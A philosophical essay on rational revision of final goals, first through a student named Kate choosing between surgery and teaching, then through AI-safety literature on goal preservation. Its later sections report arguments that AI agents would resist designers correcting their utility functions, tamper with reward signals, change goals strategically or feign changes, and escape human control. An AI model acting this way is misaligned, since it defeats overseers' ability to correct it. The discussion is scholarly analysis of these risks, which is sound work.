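Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, to understand them, without wanting to take it. More often, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, and he calls an agent that has none a *wanton*.

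He illustrates the difference with three addicts, all of whom have cravings they cannot resist:

- The *unwilling addict* wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When it loses, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him was not his own.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same conflict, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins.
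- The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. It would move him whatever he thought of it, but by wanting it to do so he has made it his own.

On this account, Kate should look at her desires to practise surgery and to teach, ask which she wants to be moved by, and identify with that one. If she sides with teaching, she may still feel drawn to surgery, but she would rather not act on that desire.

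Frankfurt puts no restriction on how Kate decides. He says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. The regress therefore returns, because Kate can ask whether she wants to be the kind of person who sides with teaching. Answering that calls for a third-order desire, which she can question in the same way. Frankfurt replies that when someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask.

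Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order desire is simply one more desire in the conflict, and adding it gives none of them authority. An agent could be as indifferent to which second-order desire wins as the wanton addict is to which first-order desire wins. Watson argues that decisiveness does not help if it means only that the agent refuses to move to a higher order of desire, since that is an arbitrary place to stop. If it means more than that, then commitment is what gives a desire authority, and Kate could commit herself directly to teaching without consulting her desires about desires.

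According to Metapsychology's review of Watson's collected essays, *Agency and Answerability*, Frankfurt later replied that Watson makes human agency too evaluative, because people do not always need to measure their desires. That is surely true of many people who are content with their goals. But Kate is asking for a reason to prefer one goal to another, and hearing that others manage without one does not help her.

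Watson's own proposal separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life.

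Kate now asks which work is most worth doing. To answer, she thinks about surgery and teaching rather than her own desires, much as Moran's deliberator looks at the sky rather than into her own mind. She can come to value work that she has never desired. She can also discover that something she took for a value is only a habit of feeling. Watson mentions people whose upbringing still makes them recoil from divorce when they no longer see any justification for staying married. Kate's horror of dropping out of medical school may be such a habit.

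An agent can question any of her values, but only from the standpoint of her other values. Watson argues that nobody can disown all her values at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to do it. This is a better limit on the questioning than Frankfurt's, since no particular value is immune and the agent does not end the questioning merely by deciding to. But a standpoint that nobody can wholly leave may still be bad. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson suggests that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have effective second-order volitions. He concedes in a footnote that the same problem affects his own essay. If Kate's parents had instilled a reverence for surgery skilfully enough, she would endorse that reverence even in her calmest moments.

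### What survives reflection

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), looks for a standard in reflection itself. She argues that a person, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The impulse gives her a reason only if she can endorse acting on it when she reflects. What she can endorse depends on her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself, such as doctor, friend or someone's daughter.

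Suppose Kate asks herself why she has not already left medical school, and finds that she dreads admitting to her family that she made a mistake. She then considers whether she could live by the principle that a person should spend 40 years in a career to avoid an awkward conversation. She could not, so the motive fails the test. Her interest in performing surgery might pass it.

A doctor can also question her identity as a doctor. It gives her reasons only while she values herself as one, and she could stop. But she could not give up every practical identity and still have reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, meaning her nature as a being that needs reasons, and that consistency requires her to value it in other people too. Korsgaard argues that the questioning ends there because a person cannot reject that identity and go on acting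 for reasons.

David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if agents must accept certain standards, someone could still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being that does much the same things without the commitments. Korsgaard's defenders answer that anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent. That seems right, and it makes the question an odd one to ask. But it does not quite settle whether being inescapable makes a standard correct. A prisoner who has to play chess every day may be unable to avoid the rules and still doubt that checkmate matters.

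Reflective endorsement also works better for rejecting motives than for choosing between acceptable ones. Kate could endorse being a surgeon because she finds the work absorbing, and endorse being a teacher for the same reason, so she would still have to choose between them.

### Making a vague goal precise

Kate may not need a standard outside her goals if some of them are not yet fully specified. Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976), argued that much of our deliberation is about what would count as achieving an end. Henry Richardson developed the idea at length in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). The reading of Aristotle that Cammack rejects describes something people do, whether or not it is right about Aristotle.

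In an example from Schmidtz, someone who wants aerobic exercise cannot act on that wish until he decides what form the exercise will take. A two-mile run would itself be exercise rather than a means to it, as would half an hour on a stationary bicycle. To choose between them, he can consider which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise of the bicycle will wake the neighbours.

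Kate could do the same. She starts from her long-held aim of doing useful work with people. She had thought this meant surgery, but after trying it she realises that by "with people" she meant people who are awake and changing their minds as she talks to them. Teaching anatomy and general practice both fit this more precise aim. She then checks each option against her other ends, such as paying off her debts and having time for a family, and adjusts whichever ends conflict.

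Richardson requires that anything that satisfies a more precise version of an end also satisfy the original. The original end therefore survives, which distinguishes making it more precise from quietly replacing it. He judges adjustments between ends by coherence, so one set of ends is better than another if its members support and explain one another better.

Coherence is easy to achieve, which is a problem for this standard. Kate could make her ends fit together either by taking up teaching or by caring less about people and staying in surgery. The usual reply is that she starts with convictions of different strengths rather than choosing among all coherent sets, and that her aim of working with people is more central to her than her attachment to the operating theatre. Wiggins adds that a good deliberator notices which of her concerns matter in a particular situation, and that she cannot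 do this by following a formula.

This explains how one resolution can be more reasonable than another *for Kate*. But it gives her no reason to trust the convictions she began with, since someone from *Brave New World* could make their own ends precise and coherent just as successfully.

An agent can still decide a great deal by making a vague goal more specific. Kate's goal of "useful work with people" rules out very little, and most of the thinking that leads her to teaching happens after she has adopted that goal.

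### Choosing a goal in order to have one

Schmidtz accepts that reasons for choosing come from ends the agent already has, but argues that such reasons can still justify a new final end. He calls some goals *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves them by acquiring other goals. In his example, a teenager named Kate has the goal of settling on a career, and she achieves it by acquiring the goal of being a surgeon.

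Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means to Kate's having a career, because her reason for *choosing* an end can differ from her reason for *pursuing* it. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige. But once she has settled on a career, she no longer needs to settle on one, and she can care about surgery for itself. Similarly, Schmidtz cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he won't necessarily stop wanting to write when he retires.

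When Kate rejects surgery as a career, her old goal of settling on a career returns and gives her a reason to look for another. She can compare the candidates using ends she never chose, such as staying alive and being good at what she does. She can also consider how she would come to feel about each one. Schmidtz describes a student who is lukewarm about every subject but expects to find philosophy worth studying for its own sake once she has taken it up. She can count that expectation as a reason to choose philosophy.

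The regress seems to return with the question of why Kate should want a career at all. Schmidtz answers with a circle:

1. Settling on a career is one way of finding something to live for.
2. Having something to live for strengthens a person's will to survive.
3. Survival starts as a biological instinct, but it becomes worth having because it allows her to pursue the things she lives for.

He argues that this circle is harmless because each link is a factual claim about what helps what. The instinct to survive starts the process, but the person's reasons don't have to keep depending on it. For people without a wish to survive, he suggests that a desire for happiness, or just to avoid boredom, could play the same part.

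The argument is most convincing as a reason for having *some* final goals. It is a weaker reason for having particular ones, since surgery, teaching and breeding show rabbits would all complete the circle if they absorbed Kate enough. It also gives her little help in deciding when to give a goal up. If she became a surgeon and grew bored, she would have lost something to live for, which would justify looking for a new goal. But if she were thoroughly absorbed in useless operations, the circle alone would give her no reason to reconsider.

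### Learning what is worth wanting

All these answers draw Kate's standard from her existing goals and values, or from her nature as an agent. Millgram thinks experience can supply one. His doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), describes why people find this hard to believe. They naturally wonder what besides an existing goal could support a conclusion about what to do. If nothing else could, nobody could reason about what to want in the first place.

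Millgram developed his alternative in *Practical Induction* (1997), where he compares learning what matters to learning facts. People draw general conclusions about the world from particular observations, and he thinks they learn what is worth pursuing in the same way. Pleasure and displeasure help them tell when something is going well or badly. In his view, pleasure is not itself the goal, just as a feeling of conviction is not what a belief is about.

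For Kate, this means treating her four years of training as evidence. She was bored in three surgical placements, two under good supervisors and one under a bad one, so bad supervision probably doesn't explain her boredom. She enjoyed tutoring both strong and weak students, though she had taken the job only for the money and hadn't expected to enjoy it. She concludes that helping people understand things is worth doing, and that it will probably be worth doing in a school too, though she has never taught in one.

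Unlike the rats that had to taste sucrose again, Kate draws a conclusion that goes beyond what she has tried. She can withdraw it if she finds that she was enjoying the students' gratitude rather than their progress.

A Humean would say that she wanted enjoyment all along and has only discovered that teaching is a means to it. Millgram can reply that this misdescribes her reasoning, because she would not accept a drug that gave her the same enjoyment while her students learned nothing. He also argues that agents who could not learn new ends would cope badly in unfamiliar circumstances, where their existing goals might not be worth having. Neither reply proves that experience shows her what is worth wanting rather than just changing what she wants. But if it only changed her wants, it would be hard to explain how she could check her conclusion against further cases and find that she had been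 mistaken.

Enjoyment can also be misleading or arrive late. Watson remarks that to someone who has never craved tobacco, few things could be more incomprehensible than ending a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. Some pleasures are available only to people who have acquired the taste, and acquiring it doesn't prove that the thing is worthwhile. Kate's boredom is similarly ambiguous. Surgery may not suit her, or she may not yet have learned to see what an experienced surgeon sees.

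Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. Someone who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music cannot give her full reason for taking it, because she would already have to appreciate the music to understand why it is worth the effort. Callard calls her an *aspirant* and says that she acts on *proleptic* reasons, which anticipate a value she grasps only in part. The student knows that her grasp is poor. She may motivate herself with reasons she does understand, such as a good mark or a treat after each concert, but she would be disappointed if she got nothing else from the class.

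Callard uses this to answer an old puzzle about how people could create their own values. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has created nothing, but if it does not, her choice of it seems arbitrary. Callard's solution is that the value the later self will understand sets the standard by which the earlier self's efforts succeed or fail, so the earlier self does not have to justify the later one.

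Kate would then treat her doubt as a question about how well she understands each kind of work. She might spend another six months with surgeons she admires, copying what they attend to and trying to find it interesting. She could do the same with teaching, where she has only glimpsed what a good teacher cares about. If she chooses teaching, it will be partly for reasons she expects to understand better later.

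This reasoning could justify almost anything, since a recruit whose cult promises that he will understand in time can also claim to be acting on a value he does not yet grasp. A defender of Callard can reply that aspiration is a kind of learning, and learners can often tell whether they are making progress. The music student begins to hear things she had missed, and can sometimes explain them to a friend. If Kate has tried sincerely for years and surgery still looks to her as it did at the start, that counts against her aspiration. But a cult can also teach its members to notice new things, so a sense of progress is only moderate evidence. An aspirant has better evidence if she can check her sense of progress against the judgement of people who gain nothing from her staying.

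### Refining, reordering and replacing

Frankfurt's procedure cannot give Kate a new goal. He points out that a person can want a desire to move her to act only if she already has that desire, so a second-order volition can only promote one existing desire over another. If Kate moves from surgery to teaching this way, she has reordered her goals, and she may have done so without a reason, since Frankfurt allows any basis for the choice. Humean accounts in which an agent compares her desires with one another also only allow her to reorder them. Hume's own account allows an agent to lose a final goal when she corrects a false belief, although he would not say that reason had judged the goal.

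Specification, in the strict sense, keeps a goal and makes it more precise. Richardson's appeal to coherence also allows an agent to drop a goal. Kate might find that surgery fits so badly with everything else she cares about that she should give it up, even though she had valued it for its own sake. Watson's account permits the same change, and also lets her replace surgery with something she had never wanted. Korsgaard gives her grounds for abandoning a goal, but she must find a replacement herself. In each case, the rest of her outlook, or her nature as an agent, stays the same while she makes the change.

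Schmidtz offers the clearest account of how an existing goal can give someone a reason to acquire a new final goal, one pursued for its own sake. Suppose Kate wants something to live for and takes up teaching as a final goal. Her deeper goal gives her a reason to adopt some final goal, but not a reason to choose teaching in particular.

Only Millgram and Callard allow Kate a reason for that choice that comes from outside her existing goals. If either is right, she can replace surgery with teaching because teaching is better, not just because it suits her other aims. Both answers still depend on something she has not examined. For Millgram it is her tendency to find some things pleasant and others not, and for Callard it is her ability to tell growing understanding from mere habituation. She could examine these too, but she would have to rely on something else to do so.

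The regress therefore prevents an agent from judging everything at once, but not from replacing any particular final goal for a reason, provided the agent can trust something else in the meantime. Kate could trust something other than a goal. She may also reach a sound verdict but keep applying for surgical posts, which is a different kind of failure.

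## Whether a rational agent would change its final goal

Kate could have a reason to give up surgery because she judged it by something other than surgery. Several decision theorists and AI researchers argue that an ideally rational agent would instead judge every option by its final goal, including the option of changing that goal. By that standard, a change would usually look like a mistake.

### The case for keeping a goal

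Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system will try to protect its utility function from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might make it want to burn them instead, and it would then destroy what it once loved. An agent that can foresee this while it still loves books has a strong reason to prevent the change.

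Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it is still pursuing it later. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns of a better means. Bostrom thinks that keeping the final goal matters even more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy pursues the same goal.

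Omohundro also expects these systems to represent their goals explicitly. Programmers may leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, but a system that expects its later versions to modify themselves has a reason to work out what its goal is and write it down for them. On this view, an agent examines its final goal to protect it rather than to question it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tested how general the tendency is by imagining an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking whether instrumental rationality alone makes some choices more likely than chance. Gallow found that it favours choices that preserve the agent's desires. Omohundro and Bostrom also predict a bias towards survival and acquiring resources, but Gallow found neither. The result is fairly weak, because if the agent has five options, "more likely than chance" means a probability above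 one in five, which may still be well below a half.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated the argument mathematically and found that it holds only for agents of a certain design. They describe a chess program that submits its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

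In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step *t*: an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the utility function *u*ₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step. It can keep its goal by choosing the function it already has. Let *h*ₖ be everything that has happened up to step *k*, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount that makes later events count for less. The designer has to settle two questions:

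- Does the agent score future events with the utility function it has now, or with the one it will have by then?
- When it predicts its own behaviour, does it allow for the fact that a new utility function will make it act differently?

Write E for what the agent expects if its present policy goes on choosing its actions, and E′ for what it expects if each future action comes from the policy it will actually have by then. Three kinds of agent maximise different sums, each running over all steps *k* from *t* onwards:

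- The *hedonistic* agent maximises E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)], so it uses its future utility functions.
- The *ignorant* agent maximises E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], so it uses its present utility function but overlooks the change in its behaviour.
- The *realistic* agent maximises E′[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)], so it uses its present utility function and foresees the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. In the first two, *V*(π) is the agent's own estimate of the value of following policy π.

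**Hedonistic agents rewrite their goals.** Let π′ be the policy of always choosing a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. This policy scores 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). No policy can score higher, so *V*(π) ≤ *V*(π′) for every policy π, after any history. The same is true of a hedonistic agent that foresees the change in its behaviour.

**Ignorant agents are indifferent to self-modification.** If policies π and π″ differ only in how they modify the agent at one step, then *V*(π) = *V*(π″). The agent has no reason to seek or avoid rewriting itself, so it may rewrite itself by accident.

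**Realistic agents make only harmless changes.** Suppose that the agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by its original utility function *u*₁. Let πₜ be whatever policy it has at step *t*, and let *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) be the value, by *u*₁ and with foresight, of taking action *a* after history *h*. Then

*Q*₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

for every history *h* that actually comes about. In other words, however the agent has modified itself, it still acts as well by its original standard as it would have done without any modification.

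The proof of this last theorem works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would do worse by *u*₁ after some observation it thinks possible. Keeping its old policy has a higher expected value by *u*₁, so an optimal agent will not adopt the worse one. Whatever policy it adopts is therefore still optimal by *u*₁, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Hibbard (2012) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard showed only that one of the optimal policies leaves the agent unmodified, whereas their theorem covers all optimal policies.

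An example with invented numbers shows how the three agents differ. Suppose the chess program's utility is 1 for each game it wins and 0 for any other game. If it keeps this goal, it will win 60% of its games in the long run. If it rewrites its goal to "always satisfied", it will stop trying and win only 5%.

| Agent | Average score it expects if it keeps its goal | Average score it expects if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
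|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 because its new utility function will give even lost games a perfect score. The ignorant agent counts only wins, but wrongly assumes that it will keep playing as well as before. The realistic agent also counts only wins, but predicts that it would lose nearly all its games. Discounting multiplies every figure in the table by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change the comparison.

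Only the realistic agent of the three behaves as Omohundro argued. Everitt and colleagues remark that it is nearly tautological that this agent does well by its original goal, since that is what it maximises. They also show that intelligence does not make an agent realistic, because a hedonistic agent could foresee every consequence of the command and still send it.

### What the theorem assumes

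The agent in the theorem always chooses the best action and knows which of its actions would modify it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with limited rationality. The paper considers agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, model the world inaccurately or discount the future at the wrong rate. The ability to self-modify can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goal can gradually drift away from it. Every real agent has some of these faults, so a real agent may lose its goal even if it has a good reason to keep it.

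The agent must also care about the future. If γ were 0, nothing it did after the present step would count, and even a realistic agent would be indifferent to having a different goal tomorrow.

Another assumption is that neither the agent's utility function nor its environment responds directly to its self-modifications, which can affect the world only by changing what the agent does. This excludes an agent that enjoys changing its goals. It also excludes cases where others can see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly.

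The theorem concerns changes to the utility function, not to the evidence that the function takes as input. A chess program that would never rewrite its goal might still tamper with the software that reports who has won. Omohundro says that this depends on how the designer formulates the goal. If the goal is to make the number in a "games won" register as large as possible, the program can increase the number directly, but altering the register does nothing to achieve the goal of winning games.

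A realistic agent will protect a bad goal for the same reason it protects a good one. If the designers made a mistake in *u*₁ and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction would lower its expected utility as measured by *u*₁. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents. They also warn that if learning about values would change the agent's initial utility function, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

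### When changing the goal serves the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, so that the agent can get what it wants only by changing the function. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. An agent might also delete part of a very large utility function to save storage space if it never expects to need that part.

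The most important exceptions arise when other agents can see what an agent's goals are. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. This change serves its old goal, because it can't make paperclips if it is switched off. The AI later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to because its goal has changed.

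Miller and colleagues argue that changing a goal can be part of the best way to serve it, because others respond to the agent's utility function itself. Keeping the old goal and only behaving as if it had changed may therefore not work as well. They think most cases will meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

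A game they describe shows how this works, though the payoffs here are invented. Alice can be nice to the agent, which is worth 10 to it, or mean, which is worth 0. The agent promises to reward her for being nice, which would mean giving up 3. Once she has been nice, though, it would gain nothing by giving the reward. Alice expects this, so she is mean and the agent gets 0. Now suppose the agent first changes its utility function so that breaking a promise is worth −5 to it, and Alice can see the change. The agent would then rather give up 3 than lose 5, so Alice is nice and the agent ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

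Threats can work in the same way. An agent is a poor target for blackmail if others can see that it has made itself strongly averse to giving in. But an agent that can rewrite its goals is also harder to trust. It would do better still if it could trick Alice into thinking it had changed, or arrange to change back later, and she has reason to suspect both.

A series of such changes can end very badly by the standard of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with an AI that maximises thumbtacks, and that both agree to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. The two allies calculate that the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants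 to get rid of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. It could have avoided this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original goal, but the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it.

These cases violate the assumption that the world does not respond directly to an agent's modifications, so they are consistent with the theorem. Gallow describes an exception that involves no other agents. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each press of that button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left one again. The agent can keep its present goal only by never pressing the left button, which would defeat the goal. In Everitt and colleagues' model the agent can combine any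 ordinary action with any goal, so this problem cannot arise.

In all these cases, the agent's reason for changing its goal comes from the old goal. The paperclip maximiser revises its final goal by reasoning, but it never considers whether paperclips are worth making. Kate asked that question about surgery, and these exceptions don't help to answer it.

### A dispute about timing

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. The agent therefore never fails to take the means to a goal it has, so it does nothing irrational. This argument is compatible with the claim that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

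A defender of goal preservation can argue that when the chess program sends the command, its goal is still to win games, and sending the command will make it lose most of them. Judged by that goal, the choice is the same kind of mistake as giving away its queen for nothing.

This seems right about the chess program, because there the change of goal is an action the agent selects for its consequences. People do not usually lose their goals that way. Kate considers whether surgery is worth doing, and she wants it less as she comes to think that it is not. She does not evaluate giving up her goal as a means to performing more operations. If her loss of the goal is a change of mind rather than a choice among actions, Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it, and Southan and colleagues are right that it need not involve any failure to take a means to an end. But they have not shown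 that such a change would be rational, which would require Kate to have a good reason to think that surgery is not worth doing.

### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Bostrom combines goal-content integrity with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis allows for an extremely intelligent agent that only wants to count grains of sand. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as an agent that wants to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

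Bostrom deliberately makes no claim about rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will occur on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an agent could be very good at achieving its goals without being able to recognize which goals are worth having.

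Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this definition is too narrow for how people use the thesis. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would need *general* intelligence to escape control, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting. But they hold that the orthogonality thesis is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. Since the two premises use different notions of intelligence, they argue, the conclusion does not follow.

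Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a system expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. To have these thoughts, it must be able to reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say a human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it.

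They consider four ways in which someone might deny that a generally intelligent agent would revise its goals, and reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to each:

- *The agent could not reflect on its goals.* Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon in rejecting this. A superintelligence outdoes people in virtually every domain, and ethical reasoning is one of them.
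- *It could reflect but would not.* Häggström leaves this open. The agent would constantly review its instrumental goals, but how often it reviewed its final goal might depend on its design.
- *It would reflect but never revise.* This is nearly right, according to Häggström. An agent that wants paperclips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead needs a criterion for deciding. Since it still wants paperclips, it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will usually be its present one.
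- *It would revise its goals but not act on the new ones.* Häggström rejects this because an AI's goal, by definition, is whatever the AI acts to achieve.

Häggström's exception to the third reply is an ultimatum. A more powerful AI reads the paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maximiser agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

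The fourth reply works only for operative goals. An agent could revise a represented or self-attributed goal without changing its operative one. Häggström rules this out only by defining "goal" differently, which does not show that it cannot happen.

The disagreement is mainly about the third reply. Häggström assumes that an agent must judge its final goal by that same goal. This is one answer to the regress that Kate faced, and philosophers such as Korsgaard and Millgram reject it for human beings. Müller and Cannon do not explain what other criterion an AI would use or why it would care about that criterion. They have good grounds for saying that a generally intelligent agent could *consider* whether winning at Go is worthwhile, but not for concluding that this would make it stop wanting to win.

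The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal all along would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that", rather than to maximise paperclips. A sceptic explains away the runner who gives up the marathon in the same way, by finding a deeper goal that stayed the same. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind.

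### Whether moral truths could move an agent

Müller and Cannon's imagined Go program might think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the program could consider this claim but might not accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", then the claim about killing humans is also false, because holding other things equal includes holding the number of wins equal.

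One could define "negative utility" without reference to the program's goal, for example as more violations of the Ten Commandments. The claim would then be true, and the program could work that out. But its goal concerns Go, not the Ten Commandments, so the claim might give it no reason to change that goal.

Häggström admits that this reasoning would fail if three controversial claims in moral philosophy were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but does not rule it out. If it is true, every sufficiently intelligent agent that reflects for long enough will arrive at the same goal, whereas the orthogonality thesis implies that such agents can settle on almost any goal. Häggström adds an intermediate possibility,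 suggested by Stuart Armstrong, that reflection leads agents to one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they start.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that the claim about motivation gives less assurance than it seems to that an AI would act morally. The claim is known as *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards it. But a professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist would accept that such a person could exist but deny that she was making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, an AI might explain correctly that killing is wrong and then kill people without hesitation. Internalists would deny that it had sincerely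 judged killing to be wrong, but this would not make the AI any less dangerous.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to derive an AI's motives from the meaning of "moral judgement". It does not refute the stronger claim, about how minds work, that understanding why something is wrong causes an agent to care. Dung cites Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a system could not easily learn one without the other. Dung answers that even perfect moral reasoning is an ability, and an agent may have no motive to use it to change its goals.

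Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. One explanation is that people's only real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This saves the argument but has a serious drawback, because it implies that neither Kate's devotion to surgery nor most of what people deliberate about is a final goal. Dung's other explanation is that in many AI systems training fixes the final goal independently of the system's reasoning, which may not be true of people.

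In support of this, Dung notes that researchers can train a system to maximise almost any reward function very well, including a pointless one. Some programs for playing video games have learned to go round in circles for ever because that earned points. Dung assumes that the reward function determines the system's goal, which was not true of the CoinRun agent. But that agent still supports Dung's main point, because it kept its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. So in simple systems, skill and goal can vary independently. As Dung says, it is an open question whether researchers could use just any reward function to train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

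### Reflection that starts from the wrong place

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems to reflect on their goals and change some of them. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that this will not bring the goals closer to ours, because an AI will use its current preferences to decide which preferences to have. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but when people reflect on what they want, few decide to spend their lives donating to sperm banks. People would rather love a few children, and they judge their goals by that preference rather than by how well those goals spread their genes.

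One argument contrasts a faulty belief with a strange goal. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions are useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal. When it reflects on this goal, it notices that having it leads to more giant cheesecakes, which it regards as good.

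Reflection could still remove goals that people would want an AI to keep. Suppose training gives an AI an impulse of curiosity that it follows for its own sake. If the AI has no attachment to being curious, it may decide that it can calculate which information is worth gathering, and get rid of the impulse. This would be goal revision in the full sense, since the AI would drop a final goal because it judged the goal unnecessary. By the argument from goal preservation, the AI would instead keep the impulse, because an agent that gives up curiosity will satisfy its curiosity less.

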